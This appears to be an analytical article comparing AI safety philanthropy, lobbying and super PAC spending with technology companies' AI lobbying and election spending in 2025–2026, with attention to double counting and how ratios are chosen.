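Most of the difference comes from what the money funds. Coefficient's total mostly covers technical safety, security and field-building. Policy grants go largely to think tanks such as RAND, which don't openly press for laws. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a decade in which donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take AI risk seriously, and only recently turned to the general public.

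The law also discourages giving to 501(c)(4)s. Eevee points out that large foundations are 501(c)(3)s and face restrictions on funding such groups. Dickens keeps most of his charitable money in a donor-advised fund, which he can't use for political groups, so he had to plan two separate sets of gifts. Coefficient can avoid the problem by giving through its own 501(c)(4), the Action Fund, but many smaller donors don't have one.

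Timing accounts for some of the rest. In 2024, ARI and its charitable arm together took in $6.3 million more than they spent. A funder's total would already include that money, but a count of spending doesn't yet.

Spending has probably grown a good deal since. Impala lists $16.8 million of support for ARI from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund (the former name of Coefficient's 501(c)(4)), but doesn't give a year. ARI's 501(c)(4) reported only $5.7 million of revenue for 2023 and 2024 combined. If the $16.8 million is right and all went to that arm, at least $11 million of it came after 2024, which is more than four times what the group spent in 2024. Political fundraising has grown faster. Public First Action said in June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

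## How do the totals compare with corporate lobbying?

Six large technology companies spent roughly 7 to 20 times as much on federal AI lobbying in 2025 as four of the main groups that press for AI laws. The range assumes that AI accounted for 10% to 50% of the biggest companies' lobbying spending, because nobody has published the actual share.

The ratios people cite are far more lopsided. The forum post that urged donors to support 501(c)(4)s compared over $100 million of industry lobbying with $310,000 of lobbying by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which it called the biggest AI safety 501(c)(4), a ratio of more than 300 to 1. But Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI work in the same year, so a critic could use the same $100 million figure to argue that AI safety donors outspent industry by 3.5 to 1.

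### One dollar figure for many issues

On the U.S. Senate's quarterly lobbying form, firms report their income from a client and organisations report their own expenses. Each gives a single good-faith estimate, rounded to the nearest $10,000, without dividing it among issues.

Lobbying disclosures have no standard category for AI, so filers choose a broader heading, such as science or taxes, and mention AI in a free-text box.

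This matters a great deal for Meta or Google, though hardly at all for a group that lobbies only on AI. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) notes that the five biggest technology companies also lobby on privacy, digital taxes, trade, copyright, online safety and Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that even the $1.2 million OpenAI spent in the second quarter of 2026 covered copyright, cloud computing, infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy.

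A published figure for "AI lobbying" is therefore either the entire lobbying budget of a company that works on AI or an estimate of the share spent on AI issues. Most of the well-known figures are entire lobbying budgets.

### $92 million, and then $130 million

Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) reports that lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI in the first three quarters of 2025. The reporters searched lobbying firms' filings for a list of keywords and added up all the income on every filing that matched. If a client paid a firm $50,000 to lobby on taxes, trade and AI, the full $50,000 went into the total.

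The keywords include "artificial intelligence" and "large language model", but also "robotics", "big data", "internet of things" and "smart glasses", so the count is too high for the firms it covers. It is too low for corporate lobbying as a whole because it leaves out reports that companies file for their own lobbyists.

It is also out of date. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, published in March 2026, used the same method and found almost $130 million for all of 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. The later figure is better for an annual comparison.

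Both figures include spending by groups that want AI rules, so some of the money that people cite as the AI industry's advantage came from its opponents. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025 to press for copyright protection against AI companies, among other things. The American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic or Apple did. The total very probably includes fees paid by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), since its outside firms lobby on AI regulation.

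### One lobbyist in four

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted lobbyists instead of dollars. It found 3,570 whose reports mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centers in 2025, or 26% of the 13,699 federal lobbyists that the research group OpenSecrets counted for the year. The share was 11% in 2022.

Public Citizen counted anyone who lobbied on AI even once in a single quarter. Someone who spent most of the year on hospital payments and raised AI once therefore counts as much as OpenAI's full-time lobbyist. Public Citizen acknowledges this in its report, describing AI as "at least some part of their portfolio". Retellings that describe a quarter of Washington's lobbyists as "pushing AI-related agendas" omit this qualification.

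Some of the growth may be relabelling. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told Bloomberg Government that people who already lobbied on technology had probably "rebranded" themselves as AI lobbyists. The search also misses some relevant work, such as data center lobbying that a filer describes only as "energy infrastructure".

Public Citizen's less famous figures are more useful for comparing the two sides. It counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, so a lobbyist with five AI clients counts five times. Corporations and their trade groups had 5,016 of these pairings in 2025, while unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients had 1,094. That ratio of 4.6 to 1 is a big advantage for corporations, but far smaller than 300 to 1. Not all of the non-corporate clients want stricter AI rules, and some of the corporate ones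 do, including some in the music industry.

### Issue One's changing list of companies

Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, adds up companies' entire federal lobbying budgets. Its *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* reports a total of $71 million for eight companies in 2025, of which Meta spent $26.29 million.

The choice of companies suits a study of technology lobbying better than one of AI. The total leaves out Amazon and Anthropic but includes a combined $10 million from TikTok's owner ByteDance, Snapchat's owner Snap, and X. ByteDance was fighting a law that would have banned TikTok in the United States.

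The reports also cover different groups. *As Big Tech Gears Up for the 2026 Midterms* (Minkin, 2025) gives a total of $50 million for seven companies, not including Nvidia, over the first nine months of 2025. *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (Issue One, 2026) gives $41.8 million for the first half of 2026, but for a larger group that includes two trade associations. Comparing these totals would therefore reveal very little about the trend. *Lobbying Disclosures* also reports that the larger group spent $38 million in the first half of 2025, so its spending rose by 10% in a year.

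That report dates the $41.8 million to April through June in its subheading but to January through June in its text. The text must be right, because the second-quarter figures it lists add up to about $21.5 million. A reader who relied on the subheading and multiplied by four would get $167 million a year instead of $84 million.

### Different totals for the same company

Issue One's figures are sometimes higher than those from other sources. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, a summary of Bloomberg's figures by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a breakdown for 2025 that can be compared with Issue One's.

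| Company | *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* | Issue One |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29M | $26.29M |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.10M | $16.62M |
| Microsoft | $9.36M | $10.1M |
| Nvidia | $4.9M | $4.95M |

The gap persists in 2026. For the second quarter, Axios reports lobbying spending of $3.57 million for Google and $2.69 million for Microsoft, while Issue One reports $5.3 million for Alphabet and about $3 million for Microsoft.

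For Alphabet, subsidiaries could explain part of the gap. Google lobbies under several legal names, three of which Bloomberg Government combines in its count, and Alphabet also owns Waymo, the driverless car company. Issue One may also have added some outside firms' reports to the companies' own. If the companies had already included those firms' fees in their totals, as they should, the higher figures would count some money twice.

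The same problem may affect the newest figures. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million combined in the third quarter of 2026. That was 23% more than in the second quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. But Issue One's figures for the same three companies in that quarter add up to $4.4 million. Comparing Issue One's second-quarter total with POGO's third-quarter total would show a 70% increase instead of 23%.

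POGO's growth rates should still be sound if it used one method throughout. It found that the three companies spent 61% more than in the third quarter of 2025. But their spending is still small compared with that of the biggest companies. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

### How the choice of numbers reverses the result

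The forum post's "over $100 million" closely matches the $109 million that technology companies spent on lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026). That total again covers the companies' whole lobbying budgets. The table shows how the comparison changes with different 2025 figures for each side.

| Industry side | Other side | Ratio |
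|---|---|---|
| Technology companies' federal lobbying, over $100M | Center for AI Safety Action Fund's lobbying, $310,000 | More than 300 to 1 |
| Technology companies' federal lobbying, over $100M | ARI's lobbying, about $1.4M | About 70 to 1 |
| Corporate lobbyist–client pairings, 5,016 | Non-corporate pairings, 1,094 | 4.6 to 1 |
| OpenAI's federal lobbying, $2.99M | ARI's lobbying, about $1.4M | About 2 to 1 |
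| Technology companies' federal lobbying, over $100M | Coefficient's AI commitments, $351M | 1 to 3.5 |

The top ratio at least uses lobbying figures for both sides, but it compares a whole industry with one organisation. It also includes Amazon's lobbying on taxes, while the organisation lobbies only on AI.

The Action Fund probably wasn't the biggest spender on its side either. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) reported $230,000 in one quarter of 2024, and Legis1 gives its total as $2.81 million over roughly two years, or about $1.4 million a year. ARI's agenda is broader than catastrophic risk, which may be why the post didn't treat it as an AI safety group. Including ARI cuts the ratio by more than three-quarters.

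The bottom ratio has a more basic problem, because most of the $351 million has nothing to do with lobbying. Of that total, $157 million is for technical safety research, and much of the rest is for security and training. The corporate equivalent of a grant to a safety laboratory is a company's own research budget, which lobbying reports don't include. The $351 million is also money promised, some of it over several years, while companies spent the $100 million in one year.

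Coefficient can commit $351 million, so it could pay for far more lobbying if it chose to. But a comparison based on potential spending would also have to use what technology companies could afford to spend on lobbying, which is vastly more than $100 million.

### What is missing on the industry side

Company totals leave out most trade associations. Public Citizen found that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists on AI issues in 2025, more than any single company. Issue One's 2026 total includes only two associations, TechNet and NetChoice, which together spent $500,000 in the second quarter. It omits the Data Center Coalition, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic and whose lobbyists approached the White House in 2025.

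Many people who influence policy for companies also never appear by name. The registration threshold is a fifth of a person's time over three months, according to *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* by GAO, Congress's audit office. If a company employed ten policy experts who each spent 15% of their time on lobbying, none of them would count towards Public Citizen's 3,570.

Lobbying advice can also go unreported. The AI defence company TurbineOne works on its messaging with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners, but Bloomberg Government could not include the fees because the firm isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne. Public Citizen describes another gap at the federal energy regulator. A former chairman's consulting firm represents the Data Center Coalition in talks over the rules of PJM, the power market that covers all or part of 13 states. Decisions there affect what data centers pay for electricity,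 but lobbying reports don't cover the talks.

The largest omission may be corporate money that resembles philanthropy. Minkin lists academic partnerships, charitable giving and media investments among the ways technology companies shape policy, but doesn't put a total on them. At the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, 44% of 2025 revenue came from sources other than foundations and nonprofits. Industry and venture capital supplied most of that share, giving up to about $9 million for all the think tank's work. That upper limit is more than OpenAI and Nvidia together spent on federal lobbying that year.

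### What is missing on the nonprofit side

Lobbying reports leave out a bigger share of AI safety groups' policy work than of companies', because so much of the groups' work isn't lobbying. The reports don't include Horizon's fellows in Senate offices, reporters supported by the Tarbell Center, or ControlAI's sponsored videos. They left out most of the Center for AI Policy's costs, even though it existed to persuade Congress.

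Briefings are the hardest case, and they affect both sides. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reports that lobbyists for technology companies say they mainly explain AI to members and staff. Varun Krovi, then head of government relations at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, described the same approach, calling it a powerful way to build relationships "because you are not asking them to support X bill or oppose Y bill".

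A charity can give briefings like that without adding to its lobbying total, as long as it takes no view on specific legislation in them. A company can also build goodwill this way, but its reported total is more likely to include the cost because its registered lobbyists give many of the briefings. Counting the charities' briefings would be fair only if the companies' unreported briefings were counted too.

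### State capitals

Federal reports that use the disclosure law's own definition of lobbying also omit lobbying in the states, where some of the hardest fights over AI have taken place. The Action Fund, whose best-known campaign was for California's SB 1047, paid lobbyists $501,000 in 2024, according to its tax return. A comparison based only on federal reports would exclude whatever part of that went to the California campaign.

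The companies' state spending is harder to find. Capitol Weekly reports that California's largest lobbying firm, Capitol Advocacy, took in nearly $9.3 million in the first nine months of 2025, three times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in the whole year. That income covers all of the firm's clients and subjects, so it shows only that state lobbying is too large to ignore.

Safety groups also lobby in smaller states. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports that Encode and the Secure AI Project hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other in early January. The article treats this as evidence of coordination. It may be, although groups that support the same bill often hire lobbyists at the start of a legislative session. A tally based only on federal lobbying disclosures would miss both contracts.

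### Lobbyists with clients on both sides

Headcounts have another weakness, which is that one lobbyist can represent clients on different sides. Green-Lowe's series contrasted 299 corporate lobbyists with the few working for AI safety groups. One reader objected that in 2024 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and OpenAI shared several lobbyists, all from one outside firm. The reader, who did not allege a conflict of interest, argued that outside lobbyists have many clients, seldom devote themselves to one cause, and are often registered even when their work falls below the legal threshold.

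Another example is the law firm Holland & Knight, which earned $2.43 million of Bloomberg's $92 million, according to the firm's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025). Its AI clients include Waymo and the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry. In a headcount, the same person could count as both a corporate lobbyist and a public-interest lobbyist in one week.

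Some of the companies also share outside lobbying firms. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, and 31 of them came from outside firms representing at least two of the six.

Green-Lowe replied that he used the 299 to show how many people could notice a bill moving forward, not how much influence each had. He argued that with that many people watching, someone would almost certainly spot an AI bill. That is a reasonable use of a headcount. He agreed that money would be a better measure of influence if it included in-house staff, outside lobbyists, advertising, public relations and campaign donations. He didn't have those figures but was confident that industry spent far more.

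The reader's second objection is harder to test. Corporate policy teams work on competition, privacy and child protection as well as AI, so the numbers of people on each side who focus on the most advanced AI models might be closer than the totals suggest. The reader admitted that this impression could be out of date, and the growth since then makes it less likely to hold, but nobody has published a count that would settle it.

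### Comparing federal lobbying in the same year

A fair comparison uses the same activity, year and level of government on both sides, and treats mixed budgets consistently. If a tally counts only the AI share of a nonprofit's spending, it should also count only the AI share of Microsoft's lobbying spending.

Four groups that press for AI laws spent about $2.1 million on federal lobbying in 2025:

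- ARI, at its average rate of $1.4 million a year
- the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, $310,000
- Encode, $200,000 if its one known quarter was typical
- the Center for AI Policy, $152,000 in the first half of the year, according to Legis1

Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft spent a total of $66.6 million on lobbying, by Bloomberg's figures, and OpenAI and Nvidia spent $7.9 million. The table includes all of OpenAI's and Nvidia's spending, since nearly everything they do involves AI, and a range of possible shares of the other four companies' spending.

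| AI share of the four largest companies' lobbying | Six companies' AI lobbying | Ratio to the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $14.6M | 7 to 1 |
| 25% | $24.6M | 12 to 1 |
| 50% | $41.3M | 20 to 1 |
| 100% | $74.6M | 36 to 1 |

The companies spent far more than the groups at every assumed share of lobbying devoted to AI. Even if none of the four largest companies' lobbying concerned AI, OpenAI and Nvidia alone would have outspent the groups by almost 4 to 1. The claim that industry dominates federal lobbying on AI is therefore right, but the 300 to 1 ratio overstates the gap at least eightfold.

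The nonprofit figure leaves out the AI Policy Network and Palisade Research, among others. If the true nonprofit total were twice as high, every ratio in the table would halve. The corporate figure is incomplete too, since it leaves out Apple, Oracle, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Chamber of Commerce.

### Where to put Anthropic

The table also leaves out Anthropic, which doesn't fit on either side. It sells AI models and lobbies for its own interests, but it also gave $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety rules. If Anthropic's money counts, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO itself notes that some of the companies favour more oversight.

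How to classify Anthropic matters more each quarter as its lobbying spending grows. It spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and $1.97 million in the second, almost as much as the four groups spent in all of 2025. Counting Anthropic among the supporters of regulation would nearly double their side's total with a single quarter's spending, while counting it with industry would make their disadvantage look larger.

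Neither is quite fair. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that took its models offline, so some of its lobbying that quarter was presumably about getting them back online. It is best to list Anthropic on its own line.

### Comparisons over time, by state and for research

The balance was different in 2024. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying that year, an average of $440,000 a quarter. ARI's $230,000 in the third quarter was about half that average. By the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI was spending $1.2 million. Comparing advocacy groups' 2024 tax returns with companies' 2026 lobbying reports would make some of this growth look like a difference between the two sides.

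For state lobbying, the most practical comparison is probably of spending on a single bill. A researcher could take everyone who reported lobbying for or against SB 1047 in California and compare their payments while the legislature was considering it. Some filers would have lobbied on other bills too, so the researcher would have to estimate how much of their spending went to SB 1047. But all the filers would be reporting under the same disclosure rules and over the same period.

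Coefficient's research grants should be compared with a different corporate figure. Grants to think tanks that study AI policy correspond to companies' gifts to think tanks, and grants for technical safety correspond to companies' spending on their own safety teams. Nobody appears to have published either corporate total, so there is not yet a fair industry counterpart to the $351 million.

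## Does election spending belong in the comparison?

Election money belongs in a tally of AI policy funding, but in a separate column from charitable money. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). By their own accounts, the groups that want light regulation have raised 1.3 to 2.5 times as much as the groups that want stronger rules, depending on how one classifies $40 million from Anthropic.

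### Same donors, different law

In law, political gifts are not philanthropy. They earn no tax deduction, and charities may not make them.

Election spending and philanthropic money often come from the same people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is one of the founders who promised to give away 80% of their wealth. In May 2026 he gave $1 million to the super PAC Public First, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). In *AI safety money floods into political races*, Curi (2026) names two other individual donors to campaigns. One is a researcher at Redwood Research, one of Coefficient Giving's largest grantees. The other is Jacob Eliosoff, an investor active in New York's effective altruism community, who told Curi he donated because he feared a rich political group would scare candidates into silence about AI.

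The policy aims overlap too. Leading the Future wants one national AI law that overrides state laws, and its nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, runs ads for the same policy. Much of the election money isn't meant to change who wins. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, describes a strategy of giving fairly small sums to near-certain winners to buy or reward their loyalty, which is more like lobbying than trying to swing a seat.

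A tally that ignored elections would therefore miss a good deal of what donors spend to influence AI law. But adding election money to a charitable total is worse, because the total would no longer measure philanthropy and would jump every second year. It also risks repeating the Bull Moose Project's mistake of counting political gifts that may have had nothing to do with AI. Putting election spending in a separate column avoids these problems. It also has an advantage over the lobbying comparison, because both sides use super PACs, which report to the same agency under the same rules.

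### What the 2026 figures cover

Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, but federal filings showed much less. Filings before the first-quarter reports showed $50 million, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, and the group raised another $25 million in that quarter. The sum matches the "more than $75 million" that Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported in June.

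Some of the missing $65 million may have gone to Build American AI, which doesn't have to disclose its donors, and some may have been only promised. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had planned a second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future but withdrew it, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff. If the April total included that gift, $25 million of the total never arrived.

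On the other side, Public First Action said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days. That total included $20 million from Anthropic, which gave another $20 million in July, bringing the group's total to at least $100 million. There is no public donor list to check these totals against. Not all of the money is for elections. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a campaign to win support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives, which is ordinary advocacy.

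Guardrails Alliance, a newer group backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million by October. That total combines its super PAC and its 501(c)(4), so it doesn't measure election spending either.

On 14 October, Curi reported that "AI safety groups and individual donors" had spent $48 million on races in both parties, including donations by AI researchers. This figure is harder to classify. It probably includes gifts made directly to candidates, which a count of super PAC spending leaves out. It also includes Guardrails Alliance, for which Curi gives only the amount raised. Much of the $48 million is probably money already counted in the $80 million and the $11.7 million at an earlier stage, so adding it to those figures would count that money twice.

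The $79 million is the most useful total published since the election. It comes from a tracker run by the writer Molly White and covers super PACs on both sides. White's headline figure of $250 million combines AI with cryptocurrency, so quoting it as AI money overstates the AI total about threefold.

Committees' reports up to 23 November came out on 3 December, according to Inquisitr's *Trump's super PAC MAGA Inc. spent $471 million in midterms Republicans lost* (2026). The $79 million predates them but is unlikely to change much, since super PACs report late spending on races almost at once. The new reports should include more detail on late donors and leftover cash. They also show that President Trump's super PAC alone spent about six times as much as all the AI super PACs combined.

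### Raised, transferred, spent and held

White warns readers of *Tech Influence Watch* not to add its three headline figures together, because they count the same money as it passes from donors to committees to elections. The table separates these stages for the two main networks.

| Stage | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Raised, by its own account | Over $140M (April) | Over $80M (June) |
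| Transferred within the network, April to June | $20M | About $13.3M |
| Spent in the primaries | At least $23.5M | At most $27.2M |
| Held | Just over $20M (November) | $2.1M in its three super PACs (end of June) |

The spending row combines two counts. Michigan Public cites a tally by the research group OpenSecrets, which found that Leading the Future had spent $23.5 million by late June. Sledge found that the two networks together spent $50.7 million in the primaries. If all of Leading the Future's $23.5 million went to primaries, Public First spent at most $27.2 million on them.

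So the two networks spent similar amounts in the primaries, although one claimed to have raised 1.75 times as much as the other. A single contest explains much of this. By Stan's count, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. That totals about $23.1 million, while Sledge's total for the race is $21.3 million, so compilers' figures can differ by nearly 10% even for spending that committees report promptly.

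Leading the Future pulled ahead afterwards by spending about $10 million on the general election. That brings its known spending on congressional races to at least $33.5 million, and it had a little over $20 million left. The total of about $54 million fits the $75 million in its filings much better than the $140 million it announced. Staff, consultants and state races could plausibly have used up the remaining $21 million, but are much less likely to have used up the $86 million that the announced figure would leave.

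It is also unclear what some of the money bought. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's findings, reports that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. The Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes the watchdog's May complaint accusing two of the network's super PACs of using shell companies to conceal their spending. The complaint is about who received the payments, so it doesn't affect the totals above.

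### Counting a parent and its affiliates

Leading the Future passes money to one affiliated super PAC for each party, Think Big and American Mission. It sent each of them $5 million in the first quarter and $10 million in the second, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The affiliates report these transfers as money received. Adding that $30 million to the parent's $75 million would give a total of $105 million, although outside donors had given only $75 million.

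The parent's bank balance can mislead in the same way. It fell from about $51 million to $31.5 million during the second quarter, almost entirely because the parent sent $20 million to the two affiliates. The drop could be mistaken for heavy campaign spending, but the transferred money didn't reach any race until the affiliates spent it.

Public First's network has more layers. In the same quarter, Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats. Public First PAC raised $3.4 million and sent $3.3 million of it to the same committee. Adding everything these three bodies took in gives:

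$80M + $3.4M + $13.3M = $96.7M

The total includes the $13.3 million twice. Removing the duplicate leaves $83.4 million, or $80 million if Public First Action's announced total already includes gifts to its super PACs. A researcher can avoid this by counting only gifts from outside the network, or only payments by the committee that spends the money on a race.

### Is Anthropic's $40 million industry money or safety money?

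Anthropic barred Public First Action from using its first gift, announced in February 2026, to influence federal elections. When the gift was announced, many reporters assumed it would pay for campaigns, as in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. Anthropic (2026) has since said that neither of its gifts may be used to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate.

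The Campaign Legal Center nevertheless counts Anthropic's money in its total of over $180 million, describing the donations as "an open effort to elect candidates". That description doesn't fit a gift with such a restriction. Subtracting $40 million from $180 million leaves $140 million, the amount Leading the Future says it raised, so the center's total may consist largely of those two sums.

The gift can still reasonably be called industry money, since Anthropic has a commercial interest in how governments write the rules. White takes this view, and calls the Anthropic-backed side a "faction of AI money". The gift could also be called safety money because of what it pays for. Anthropic wants laws that would let governments block the release of dangerous models, including its own, and Public First Action's other donors presumably want something similar.

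The next table shows how much the comparison depends on the choice. The light-regulation side starts with Leading the Future's $140 million. The safety side starts with $100 million for Public First Action, including both of Anthropic's gifts, and $11.7 million for Guardrails Alliance.

| Treatment of Anthropic's $40M | Industry or light regulation | Safety groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety money | $140M | $111.7M | 1.3 to 1 |
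| Industry money | $180M | $71.7M | 2.5 to 1 |
| Left out of both | $140M | $71.7M | 2.0 to 1 |

The bottom row is best for an election column, because the gift can't legally pay for election work. The gift belongs under advocacy, on its own line, like Anthropic's lobbying. All three ratios rely on what the groups say they raised. If Leading the Future received only the $75 million reported in its filings, the ratio in the bottom row would be almost even.

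Leaving out Anthropic's $40 million gift does somewhat understate its effect on elections. Tax law doesn't allow election work to be a 501(c)(4)'s primary activity, and lawyers have usually taken that to mean it must be less than half of the group's spending. If Public First Action spent only the $60 million from its other donors, it could put just under $30 million into elections. If it also spends Anthropic's gift on public education, its budget rises to $100 million and the limit to just under $50 million. So although the gift can't be used for campaigns, it could let the group spend almost $20 million more of its other donors' money on them. Transformer cautions that the group may have to stay well below half. Public First Action sent roughly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was far below either limit.

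Education and campaigning are also hard to tell apart. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and urging viewers to call him in support of AI safeguards. Because the advertisement didn't tell anyone how to vote, it doesn't necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules. A tally could therefore classify it as advocacy, though voters may not have distinguished it from a campaign advertisement.

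Classifying the network's super PACs is a separate question from classifying Anthropic's gift. If they are industry groups, industry paid for all $50.7 million of the primary spending, but if they are safety groups, the two sides spent close to the same amount. "Safety groups" is the better label because these committees backed candidates who favour stronger rules. Their disclosed money came from Public First Action and from individuals, including Amodei and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. An OpenAI researcher who gives to Public First PAC is opposing a network that OpenAI's president helped to fund, so it would be odd to count both as "the AI industry".

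Smaller groups raise the same difficulty. You Can Push Back, a super PAC that spent $977,000 supporting a Colorado Democrat in a primary, gets its money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen but works mainly on AI regulation. Classifying its money by the policy it supports works better than classifying it by the donor's business, which would make it crypto money. The same is true of money from Anthropic's staff.

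### Donors the public can't see

At least $60 million of Public First Action's money came from donors it has not had to name. The light-regulation side has a similar group, Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) supported by David Sacks and run by Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff. It planned to score members of Congress on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to back. Bloomberg's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) gives its intended budget as $100 million. Adding all of that would bring the light-regulation side to $240 million, but a plan announced in March is not evidence of money raised or spent, and most of a 501(c)(4)'s budget can't go to campaigns.

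Because of these gaps, no one can work out how much charitable money funds the election groups. A foundation may give to a 501(c)(4) if it restricts the grant to charitable work such as public education, and Coefficient Giving can also give through its Action Fund. Some of Public First Action's $60 million from unnamed donors could therefore already be included in the tallies of AI safety funding, or all of it could be personal money from people who have never made a charitable grant. The source matters for estimates of advocacy funding because $60 million is more than four times the high estimate of what the main groups pressing for AI laws spent in 2024.
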